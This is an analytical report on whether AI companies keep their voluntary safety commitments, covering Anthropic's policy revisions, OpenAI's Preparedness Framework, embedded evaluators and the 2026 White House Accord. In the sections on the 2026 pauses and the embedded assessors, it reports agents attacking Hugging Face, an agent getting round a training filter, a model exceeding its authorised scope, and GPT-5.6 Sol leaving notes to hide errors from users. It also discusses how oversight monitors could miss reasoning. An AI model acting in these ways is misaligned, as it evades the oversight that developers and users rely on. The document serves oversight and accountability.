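OpenAI's clause on competitors drew attention when it appeared in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company might lower its requirements if another laboratory released a dangerous system without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival. The announcement is the most useful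 condition because it gives outsiders a chance to object. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the others.

Google DeepMind can take rivals into account without amending its safety policy. If another company's public model has the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, builds a similar comparison into its threshold. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a capability that people can already get elsewhere may not meet it.

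A safety policy based on marginal risk, which limits only the risk a company itself adds, is sound for one company but dangerous when ten adopt it. Suppose each company accepts adding up to one expected terrorist attack per century, and each adds 0.9. All ten have stayed within their limits, but together they have added nine expected attacks per century. Such policies therefore also need a limit on the total risk, which no single company can enforce.

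### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic gave this problem as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Version 2.2 had described the policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks at an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that sentence and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

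Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. Such a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or would dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has one and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good.

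Neither duty applies if several companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless. Anthropic fears this kind of race most, and the policy leaves the decision in that case to the company's judgement. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover.

In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. When announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that some of the safeguards its old policy suggested might be impossible for one company to build. RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible", and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies.

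Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

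The company considered the easier option of defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. According to Williams and Freund, the company also argued that the old rules gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Some of the original purpose remains. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic says this worked. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and put them into service in May 2025.

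Version 3.0 introduced two kinds of document to make up for the lost pledge. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also explain in a Risk Report how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead anyway. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This gives the Trust a veto it lacked under the old policy. But the board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy, so it could remove that veto.

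Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They are also concerned that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

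Another complaint is that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude from this footnote that the commitments were always conditional in principle.

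The footnote weakens, but does not remove, the case that Anthropic gave up a great deal in February 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and had to justify lowering them. Under the new one, it starts from the safeguards it already has and adopts much stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Evidence about rivals will usually be unclear, and the new policy then favours carrying on where the old one would have favoured caution.

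Williams and Freund's strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. That is true of new promises, but it is less persuasive about a pledge that outsiders had relied on for more than two years, because the pledge was valuable only if Anthropic would keep it even when doing so hurt the company.

Anthropic rewrote the policy, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels". It had never reached the point of having to pause, so it did not break the pledge, and a count of broken promises would not include this case. Some people lost trust in the company, but it suffered no obvious financial penalty. Later in 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors may have had many reasons for that, and some may have preferred a company that was free to keep going.

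### Thresholds that moved

Less noticeable amendments can matter as much as prominent ones. Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The changelogs show that it changed several rules shortly before they would have become demanding.

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard for Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3. The threats it covered had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the amendment extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 to a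 model and so had to meet the standard.

A more important threshold concerned models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.6's predecessor, so the public got much of the relevant analysis. But the policy no longer required Anthropic to make such a case for a later model that crossed the old threshold.

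The remaining threshold depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. Suppose growth in computing power triples the effective scale of AI models each year and better algorithms triple it again, for a ninefold increase. At double speed, effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold applies to the overall pace of progress. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would be unchanged and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. The company wants to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. But a laboratory could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold, and it could tell whether it had crossed only by estimating what its progress would otherwise have been.

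Some amendments loosened the policy, but version 3.2 strengthened it in April 2026 by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to demand an outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Because the policy is easy to amend, this improvement was also quick to make.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. As a precaution, the company treated it as High in cyber capability, the first of its releases to get that classification. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without all the safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required for that level.

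The critics read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any model with High cyber capability that the company used widely. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if such a model could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe this one could. It told Fortune that it was confident it had complied, and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

OpenAI may be reading the policy as its drafters intended. A model that can write an attack but can't carry out a long plan is less likely to cause harm on its own initiative. But if the company knew the text was unclear, it could have clarified the wording before the release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer, but no equivalent rule applies to safety policies.

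OpenAI's framework gave nobody outside the company the authority to settle the matter, but California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a court might consider a similar case. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy likewise left unintentional ambiguities to the judgement of the company's chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. The reviewer could have checked whether Anthropic had completed a required assessment, but the review doesn't cover whether the resulting decision was safe.

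In May 2026, OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Readers now have to compare the two documents to understand OpenAI's current obligations, and a regulator may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

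### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. This promise looked easier to check, and keeping it would have been a real sacrifice because computing power is the scarcest resource at an AI company.

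However, the wording left the size of the promise unclear. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team might have expected to use 20 units throughout the four years, or only 20 in total, which is five a year. Under either reading, the team's share would shrink as OpenAI's computing power grew. If OpenAI later had 1,000 units, the share would be 2% under the first reading and 0.5% under the second.

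The available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not deliver even a modest version of its promise. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported the same month that the team never received close to the promised 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

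Fortune's sources were anonymous, and Leike gave no figure. But Leike was supposed to receive the resources, and OpenAI has not published usage records that contradict his account. The company had promised a percentage without promising to report it, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people left the company and talked about it.

### What the compliance scores measure

Individual cases can mislead because journalists have more reason to write about broken promises than kept ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* offers a broader measure, scoring 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023. Its rubric breaks each commitment into specific criteria that researchers can check against public documents, and a company's score is the percentage of criteria it meets.

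The 16 companies scored 52% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17% and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54% (16 × 17% ÷ 5). Poor results were common even among companies that had signed a promise to protect model weights.

These scores measure disclosure, which is only loosely related to conduct. A company that protects its model weights superbly but publishes nothing about it would score lower than one with mediocre protection and a long web page describing it. Secrecy is also easier to justify in security than in other areas, because details can help attackers. But a company could name the standard it meets and the firm that checked without helping them. A zero means that outsiders have no evidence the company kept its promise, which is a failure even if its security is good.

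OpenAI's first place illustrates the limit. The company published more than its peers about the eight commitments. Its promise of 20% of its computing power was not one of them, so its apparent failure to keep that promise could not lower its score.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are simpler to test, because the signatories promised to publish safety policies by the next summit, in February 2025. Well after that deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies that had published one, including ten of the 16 original signatories. The other six, more than a third of the original group, appear to have missed the deadline, even though publication is the easiest part of such a promise to keep.

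*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so about half of what the criteria demand was missing from every policy. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear capability threshold at which a company would pause development. The scores rate the policies as written, so a company with a low score could still be following its policy fully.

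The public relies largely on companies' own admissions to learn whether they have followed their safety policies. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had run some tests without standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It had changed one evaluation without updating the policy, although the text could be read as requiring an update. Another set of tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal.

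Few companies have published anything as candid as Anthropic's account of its shortfalls. Anthropic promised to track the missing test techniques, but it responded to the late tests by extending the permitted interval from three months to six, and it replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. Both changes may have improved the tests, since staff had been rushing to meet the deadline, but they also made the same shortfalls less likely to count as breaches in future.

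### Responsible Care

Other industries have tried to govern themselves after a disaster, and researchers have had longer to study the results. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 by launching Responsible Care, a programme that required the association's members to adopt codes of conduct on matters such as preventing pollution and protecting workers. In its early years the programme had no outside verification and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

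King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. They used US government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 and adjusted for differences between plants. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than companies outside the programme.

The likely explanation is that membership gave companies the same reputation whether or not they followed the codes, so a company could benefit without paying for new equipment. The finding doesn't prove that Responsible Care made its members worse, because the firms that joined may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. But it is evidence against expecting shared norms and peer pressure to be enough. The association later required members to obtain outside certification.

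AI safety policies carry few penalties, as the early programme did, but the lack of public data on companies' conduct is a worse problem. King and Lenox could measure conduct because the law required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the programme. Nobody keeps a comparable public record of how AI companies secure their models or how often they skip a test, so a study of the same quality would be impossible today.

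### The pauses of 2026

The main evidence in the companies' favour is that several of them slowed down in the summer and autumn of 2026, at some disadvantage to themselves. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

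Eleven days later, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

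In September OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models after an agent got round an internet filter during training. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

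Only the August work on Astra clearly corresponds to a published rule. OpenAI's framework called for a halt at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI acted before it knew whether the model had reached that level. This is evidence that a threshold can influence a decision with a lot of money at stake. But OpenAI also wrote the standard for ending the halt. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with limits on its most powerful cyber functions.

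Anthropic's policy did not require the company to pause. The policy's requirements to delay apply to highly capable models and depend on what competitors are doing, and version 3.0 had removed cyber operations from its list of concerns. Version 2.2 would not have required a pause either, because it listed cyber operations only as a capability to keep under assessment. The company paused because its models had broken into other organisations' systems and continuing as before would have looked reckless.

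That explanation fits most of the pauses. They followed incidents that were already public or soon would be, they mostly lasted weeks, and each company decided when to resume. They show that managers will accept a delay when a danger is publicly visible, which is more than the harshest critics would have predicted, but they are weaker evidence of how managers would respond to a danger that only the company can see.

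GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case because, if the report is accurate, OpenAI gave up a launch date over internal test results that it could have kept private. Regulators and journalists were already watching the company closely, so the decision may not predict what it would do under less scrutiny.

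## Outside evaluators and the White House accord

The pauses of 2026 did not show how a company would respond to a danger that nobody outside it could see. Embedded evaluators address this by working inside the company, where the evidence is. On the same day in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators, and by mid-November each had announced an arrangement.

### Two pledges on 12 September

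Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". Altman replied that OpenAI would match it and give evaluators "employee-like access", a phrase that AI safety researchers later cited in criticising him, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Much of the value of employee-like access comes from chance discoveries. Suppose an engineer mentions at lunch that somebody switched off a monitoring program for three weeks in August. An evaluator with this access can ask who did it, search the company's internal messages and read the logs. An ordinary auditor, who sees the documents the company has selected, might never hear about it.

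An embedded evaluator also needs the right to tell the public what she found, which employees don't have. Anthropic includes the freedom to publish among its four requirements for evaluators. It also asks for expertise, including an understanding of how a model might fool its testers by pretending to share its developers' aims. The third requirement is independence, and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explained that the fourth is access, including to how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work. Because Anthropic chose these standards, it has little reason to object if outsiders apply them to its own evaluators.

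Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work. They have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The engineer in the example could therefore tell a METR researcher about the monitoring program.

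Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models (the design of their neural networks) stay off limits to evaluators. Companies have clear reasons to protect the first two, but excluding architecture is more troubling because a model's design can affect how dangerous it is. For example, some monitoring programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If a new design let the model do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read, those programs would catch less, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might overestimate how well they work.

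Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since its evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reported that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This should cover cases where Anthropic already knows a detail matters, but it won't help with dangers the company has overlooked, which are a large part of why it has evaluators.

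The confidentiality rules also apply within METR. Binding agreements cover the six staff, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing. Because METR also works with OpenAI, Google and Meta, Anthropic could hardly have accepted weaker rules. But if two companies had the same flaw, the METR staff who found it at one might be unable to warn colleagues studying the other.

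Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator on the highest.

| Tier | What evaluators receive | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Findings without prior approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public |
| 3 | Access like an employee's | Much the same as on tier 2 |

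SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. If SecureBio concluded that the chapter badly underestimated the danger, Anthropic could refuse to let it publish its review, and the public might never learn about the disagreement.

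It is reasonable to check a biosecurity review before publication, because its evidence could help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic could redact the dangerous passages, as it can with METR. A general right of approval also lets it withhold conclusions that carry no such risk. According to CNA, Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

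### What readers see after the redactions

METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far of what deep access can produce. METR analysed internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. The assessment was not strictly a result of the October arrangement. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the work separate from the embedded evaluators.

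METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. It also compared the public version of the August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

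METR was able to publish a finding that contradicted Anthropic's own account of a serious risk, even though the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. This suggests that METR is free to criticise Anthropic. It could have been a harder test of that freedom, because investors may have been pleased to read that Anthropic was developing its products twice as fast. A report that the company had ignored a dangerous failure would have been much harder for it to accept.

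The assessment was heavily redacted. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, whereas for the embedded team it describes only narrow, predefined categories of redaction. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether important findings depended on the missing material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. That requires a good deal of trust, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it.

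McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to "check METR's work", but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He has a point, since an exact description of how AI speeds up research is evidence of a danger but would also help others increase it. However, a company could use the same argument to hide almost any evidence of acceleration. Anthropic could provide a check without publishing the details by letting a second independent organisation read the full evidence and state whether it agrees with METR.

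The embedded team's reports should contain fewer redactions if Anthropic keeps to its narrower categories. If they are just as heavily redacted, METR will be free to say that the redactions were unjustified.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* listed individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, among METR's funders. AI companies do give METR access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research.

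Anthropic therefore can't punish METR by cutting its fee, but it could end METR's access to its unreleased models. For an organisation that studies frontier models, losing access could be worse than losing money, because donors can replace a fee but only Anthropic can provide the access. A METR researcher who had spent a year learning the company's systems would have good reason to want access for a second year.

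Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. Tom's Hardware also reported that Anthropic and Accenture had each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Such a large stake is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement of financial independence. Accenture is a very large consultancy and could survive without Anthropic, but ending the partnership might hurt the careers of the managers who run it.

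Accenture could also end up checking its own work. If the partnership built a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents and Faculty then tested it, a poor result would embarrass Accenture as well as Anthropic. Critics of private evaluators point to a similar problem in accounting, where firms have had conflicts of interest between auditing clients and selling them other services. Anthropic could reduce the problem by having Faculty test only safeguards that Accenture did not help build.

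A company that chooses its own evaluator can pick one likely to be lenient, even if that evaluator is independent. For example, if two of ten qualified organisations are known for harsh reports, the company can avoid both without influencing any findings. According to CNA, experts raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI.

CNA also carried a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed its own conditions, under which developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

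Reuters' account suggests that Anthropic made concessions during the negotiations, since it ended up without a veto over METR's findings. Amodei's public pledge to admit evaluators probably helped METR, because Anthropic then needed a credible organisation to accept its terms, and few have the necessary expertise. A refusal by METR would have embarrassed Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. It wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is sensible when a finding would show attackers how to get past a safeguard. But if an assessor finds that staff ignored an alarming test result, there is no vulnerability to fix, and a delay mainly protects the company's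 reputation.

The agreements followed on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its "pilot embedded assessors". OpenAI's protocols cover a secure place to work on site, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

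| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | OpenAI chooses the staff and can withhold some information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
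| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; the company's monitors | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves beforehand | It can use nothing outside the approved list |

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning about it would be detectable. OpenAI had already found a worrying example while training GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide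 errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

To investigate the claim about training, Apollo can examine the tasks, the rewards and the model's available reasoning, and question copies of the model saved during training. For instance, if the model started hiding errors just after OpenAI began rewarding it for short progress reports, Apollo could compare copies from before and after the change, which it couldn't do with only the finished model. However, its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. If it found signs of a different problem in another model, it would need OpenAI's agreement to investigate them.

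Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

A separate rule covers information from conversations. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo about the monitoring program that somebody switched off in August, Apollo can publish the fact only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the assessment. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it can also keep a true statement out of the report when the only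 evidence is an employee's memory.

METR will be able to set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but in the first phase it can assess only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and only within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". The assessment would not cover a smaller run that produced a more dangerous model. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had written in October that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Parts of the plan were also unfinished. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR, and its agreement to the one on monitors was only preliminary.

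Goodfire's arrangement looks least like an audit and is closer to contract work. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and OpenAI's staff will use their findings to improve safety. This could make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than a critical report would. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work progresses.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

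Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. He suspects that the company is retreating from that pledge to the weaker accord commitments, and hopes that the pilot will instead lead towards full access.

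Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its researchers, the researchers must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably make employees hesitate to report anything embarrassing.

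OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

OpenAI has a reasonable case on models and data. Large companies restrict what their own employees can see, and someone in OpenAI's sales department presumably can't examine unreleased checkpoints as Apollo can. The programme is also a large improvement on what outsiders had before. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days on site, or about 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement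 they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Six people working full-time for four months would provide roughly 500 working days.

The case is much weaker on conversations with staff. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues, and had to tell management when anyone else approached her, would not consider that normal. Altman also promised to match Anthropic, which lets METR's team talk to its staff much more freely. So the programme falls short of the pledge, at least in its first phase, though OpenAI could still honour the pledge by widening the terms.

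Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so readers may want to discount its tone, but the restrictions it describes largely match Apollo's account. The argument also applies to Anthropic, which decides what METR can learn about its models' architecture. OpenAI does better in one respect, because it has brought in four organisations with different skills, while Anthropic has so far given its highest level of access to only one.

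### The text of the Accord

Two companies made the September pledges, but six signed the Accord on 29 September. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company is to have what the text calls four "layers of controls and audits", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

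- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
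- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement, receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The layers complement each other. Suppose a control meant to keep a model off the internet fails one night in fifty. The engineers who built it may not notice, and the internal team may notice but not want to quarrel with them. An outside auditor has no such worry, and a committee of directors can order the repair even if it delays a product.

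However, each layer depends on people the company has chosen. The Accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the signatories will meet to develop the standards themselves. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, so a company could carry out all four layers without the public reading an audit. METR's terms at Anthropic would make that much harder.

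The signatories' commitment is worded more strongly than "voluntary" suggests. They call the controls and audits critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies" and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They are much more cautious about legislation. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes them as saying, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". This doesn't commit any of them to supporting a law, and a company that lobbied against one in 2027 could say that the time had not yet come.

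AP also noted that some of the companies were already doing some of what the Accord describes. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the agency that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents.

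Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement and that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. Even without legal powers, an overseer could make a difference by asking each company to name its auditor and announcing which companies had not replied.

### The dates of 3 December

The White House followed up on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. Officials met the companies and announced dates, some in firmer language than others.

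| What the companies are to do | By when | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

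The verb for the team and the auditor is CNA's paraphrase, while the other verbs are the White House's own. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quotes the promise about a roadmap most fully, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

Oddly, the weakest verb is used for the easiest task. Three directors can meet for an afternoon, whereas a company may need months to build a system that monitors its models for attempts at hacking. The reason could be innocent, such as difficulty finding independent directors over the holidays. But the committee is the layer with the authority to make managers fix a problem, so delaying it weakens the other layers.

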